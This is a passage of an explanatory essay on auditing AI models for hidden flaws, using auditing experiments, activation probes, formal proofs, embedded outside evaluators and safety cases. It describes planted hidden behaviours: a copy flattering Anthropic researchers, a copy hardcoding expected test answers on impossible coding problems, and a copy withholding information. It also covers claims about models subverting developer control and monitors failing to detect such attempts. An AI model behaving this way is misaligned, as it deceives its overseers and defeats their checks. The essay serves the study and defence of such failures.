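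One of the 14 behaviours, like the dosing error, appears only in a particular situation. The copy gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed this. But when a tool made the copy write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed up this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one copy and 14 of 16 on another.

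This worked because the triggering situation was prominent in the copy's training. A failure caused by a gap in training might leave no such clue, and the dosing model could invent thousands of patients without giving any of them both conditions. The investigator also had an answer key for its ten guesses. Someone auditing a real model has to test each guess, though Sheshadri and colleagues consider that easier than thinking of the right one.

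### Reading a model's internal activity

With their diamond vault example, Christiano and colleagues raised the possibility that a model contains correct information missing from its answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes an attempt to extract such information. Researchers trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question, and to answer normally otherwise. They then trained probes, simple classifiers also used to detect evaluation awareness, to read the right answer from the models' internal activity.

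The probes often indicated the right answer even when "Bob" made the model give a wrong one, especially when they read the middle layers of the network. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the model's truthful and untruthful scores. For example, if a model scored 0.9 without "Bob" and 0.4 with it, the probe would score about 0.85. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, it recovered 75% of the gap. The 75% figure is more relevant to finding hidden failures, because people would want to train a probe on questions they can answer and use it on questions they can't.

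The researchers also tried anomaly detection, which flags internal activity that differs from the activity behind trusted answers. It scored 0.95 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. It could be useful against unknown flaws because nobody has to specify the flaw beforehand. But it might also flag many harmless answers just because the questions are unusual.

The quirky models could give the right answer, as they did whenever "Bob" was absent. The dosing model might be similar if it had worked out that 25 mg was correct but had learned from the pharmacists' ratings to recommend 50 mg. A probe might then recover the correct dose. But if the model had never combined the two reductions, its internal activity would not contain the right answer.

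Sheshadri and colleagues tested newer ways of reading internal activity on their 56 models, with mixed results. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, separates a network's activity into features that people can often name. On a copy that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded once in 16 attempts without this tool and eight times with it, after using features related to AI governance to choose what to ask. But two tools that only varied the prompts succeeded 15 times. Across the easiest group of copies, tools that used internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they lowered it slightly on copies with the stronger training against confession.

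Sometimes a tool found a clue that the investigator couldn't interpret. One copy cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder identified a feature for the format of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. More capable investigators may make better use of such clues. For now, these results are evidence that internal activity can help investigators decide where to look, but weaker evidence that searching it would find most unknown flaws.

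### What a machine-checked proof can cover

A proof can cover every input in a range, including those no tester has tried. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used an automated prover on a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. They proved, for example, that one of its neural networks would always advise a sharp right turn when another aircraft was close and approaching from the left. This was possible because each network had only 300 internal units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and because they could define "close" as an exact number. Such proofs become much harder as networks grow, and large language models are far larger than these networks.

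People can more easily prove things about what a model produces, or about the software around it, than about the model itself. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written by a model, so nobody has to trust the model. It can also check a proof that a program sorts any list correctly, or that a filter blocks every dose above a fixed limit. People can state all of these claims exactly, but nobody has an exact definition of good medical advice or of an explanation that doesn't mislead, so a computer has no statement to check in those cases.

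Suppose the hospital has the language model pass each patient's details to a small program, which halves the dose once for each condition. A proof could establish that the program does this for every possible patient, but not that the model had extracted the antifungal from a doctor's notes or that halving the dose twice was medically sound. If the pharmacists wrote their mistaken rule into the program's specification, the computer would accept a proof that the program followed it, and patients with both conditions would still get 50 mg.

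### Letting outsiders look inside the company

A developer can also let outsiders search for failures. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing cannot catch problems that arise earlier, while the company's own staff are using the model, or show whether the company's monitoring covers all of that use.

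In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Outsiders can examine this material and publish their conclusions. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

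METR had already been examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had described the speed-up as significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, which put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

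So the public report understated the acceleration mainly by leaving out the company's doubts, much as doubts about missile accuracy disappeared before the figures reached the people who used them. An outsider with only the public version could not have noticed this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had by then crossed its own early-warning threshold.

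Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence missing. Its estimate of the acceleration was also uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

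Few redactions are not necessarily a good sign. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the three evaluators had seen only the company's internal report, so they had less to disclose.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026, with four outside organisations. Apollo Research is assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire is studying models'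 internal activity during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The terms that Apollo Research accepted, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes, differ from METR's at Anthropic:

| Review | What the evaluators could examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues at Anthropic | The internal risk report | Anthropic could veto all of it |
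| METR on the speed of Anthropic's research | Internal performance data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo Research also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the evaluators can report that. Reporting the refusal would help readers judge a finding whose evidence is missing, but not one that the evaluators never reached.

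Critics think the access is too narrow for that reason. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx thinks employees help evaluators by telling them what they have missed. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

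All these evaluators work with the company's permission, which limits their independence even if they own no shares in it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund this work. It also says that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years.

### Safety cases

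OpenAI intends the outside assessments to complement its safety cases. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a broad claim into narrower ones, which makes it easier to see where evidence is missing. Apollo Research will assess four such claims about whether a model tries to subvert its developers' control:

- Training did not encourage subversion.
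- Demanding tests and red-teaming do not bring it about.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- Monitors could detect reasoning that leads to it.

The claim that no model has attempted subversion rests on no attempt having been detected. That is weak evidence unless monitors could have detected one, which the safety case addresses in a separate claim. If Apollo Research found that monitors would miss half of all attempts, OpenAI would know how much to discount the lack of detections.

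A hospital could write a safety case for the dosing model in the same way. It would divide "The model gives correct doses" into claims about single conditions, combinations of conditions and unusual wording. The 10,000 questions would support the claim about single conditions, but there would be no evidence listed for combinations. If nobody had thought to list combinations separately, the case would look complete despite that gap.

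A long clean record can also weaken a safety case, because the people preparing it may already believe the system is safe. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. The aircraft had a safety case, which was supposed to identify hazards of this kind. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for some 30 years, and so the work became a paperwork exercise.

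### Whether each remedy only creates another clean record

The Nimrod illustrates a general objection. If auditors search a model and find nothing, a hospital that relies on their report is again trusting a search that found nothing. The auditors' tools could have blind spots, and so could the people who test those tools. Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that one of the classifiers it uses to screen for dangerous content had left a gap for eleven months before the company noticed.

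No remedy escapes this objection completely. But a second method doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, as long as it tends to fail on different things. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, the investigator sometimes read transcripts from Petri, a program that turns short instructions into long test conversations. Its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%, which makes Petri look useless. The results for two behaviours give a different impression:

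| Hidden behaviour | Found by conversation alone | Found with Petri's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 attempts | 41 of 64 attempts |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 attempts | 37 of 64 attempts |

If the two methods failed independently, an auditor who tried each once would find the excessive agreement about 74% of the time and the concern for animals about 97% of the time. Either method alone would do badly on one of them. Litvak's reviewers likewise found 93 errors, up from 71, when they combined different systems.

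Methods that look different can still share a weakness. Litvak's systems came from several companies, yet all missed the same seven omissions, and nearly every tool failed on Sheshadri and colleagues' hardest models. Auditors have to try the methods on the same planted flaws to find out how much their weaknesses overlap. They should also look for methods that rely on different knowledge.

For the dosing model, one such method is a blood test. A laboratory could measure the drug's concentration in a sample of patients and compare it with the safe range. Nobody would need to suspect the model or know that the right dose was 25 mg. The hospital would have to include patients with several conditions, because a small random sample would probably contain none of the ten affected each year. But if it tested even a few of those ten, their high concentrations could reveal an error that every pharmacist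 had approved.
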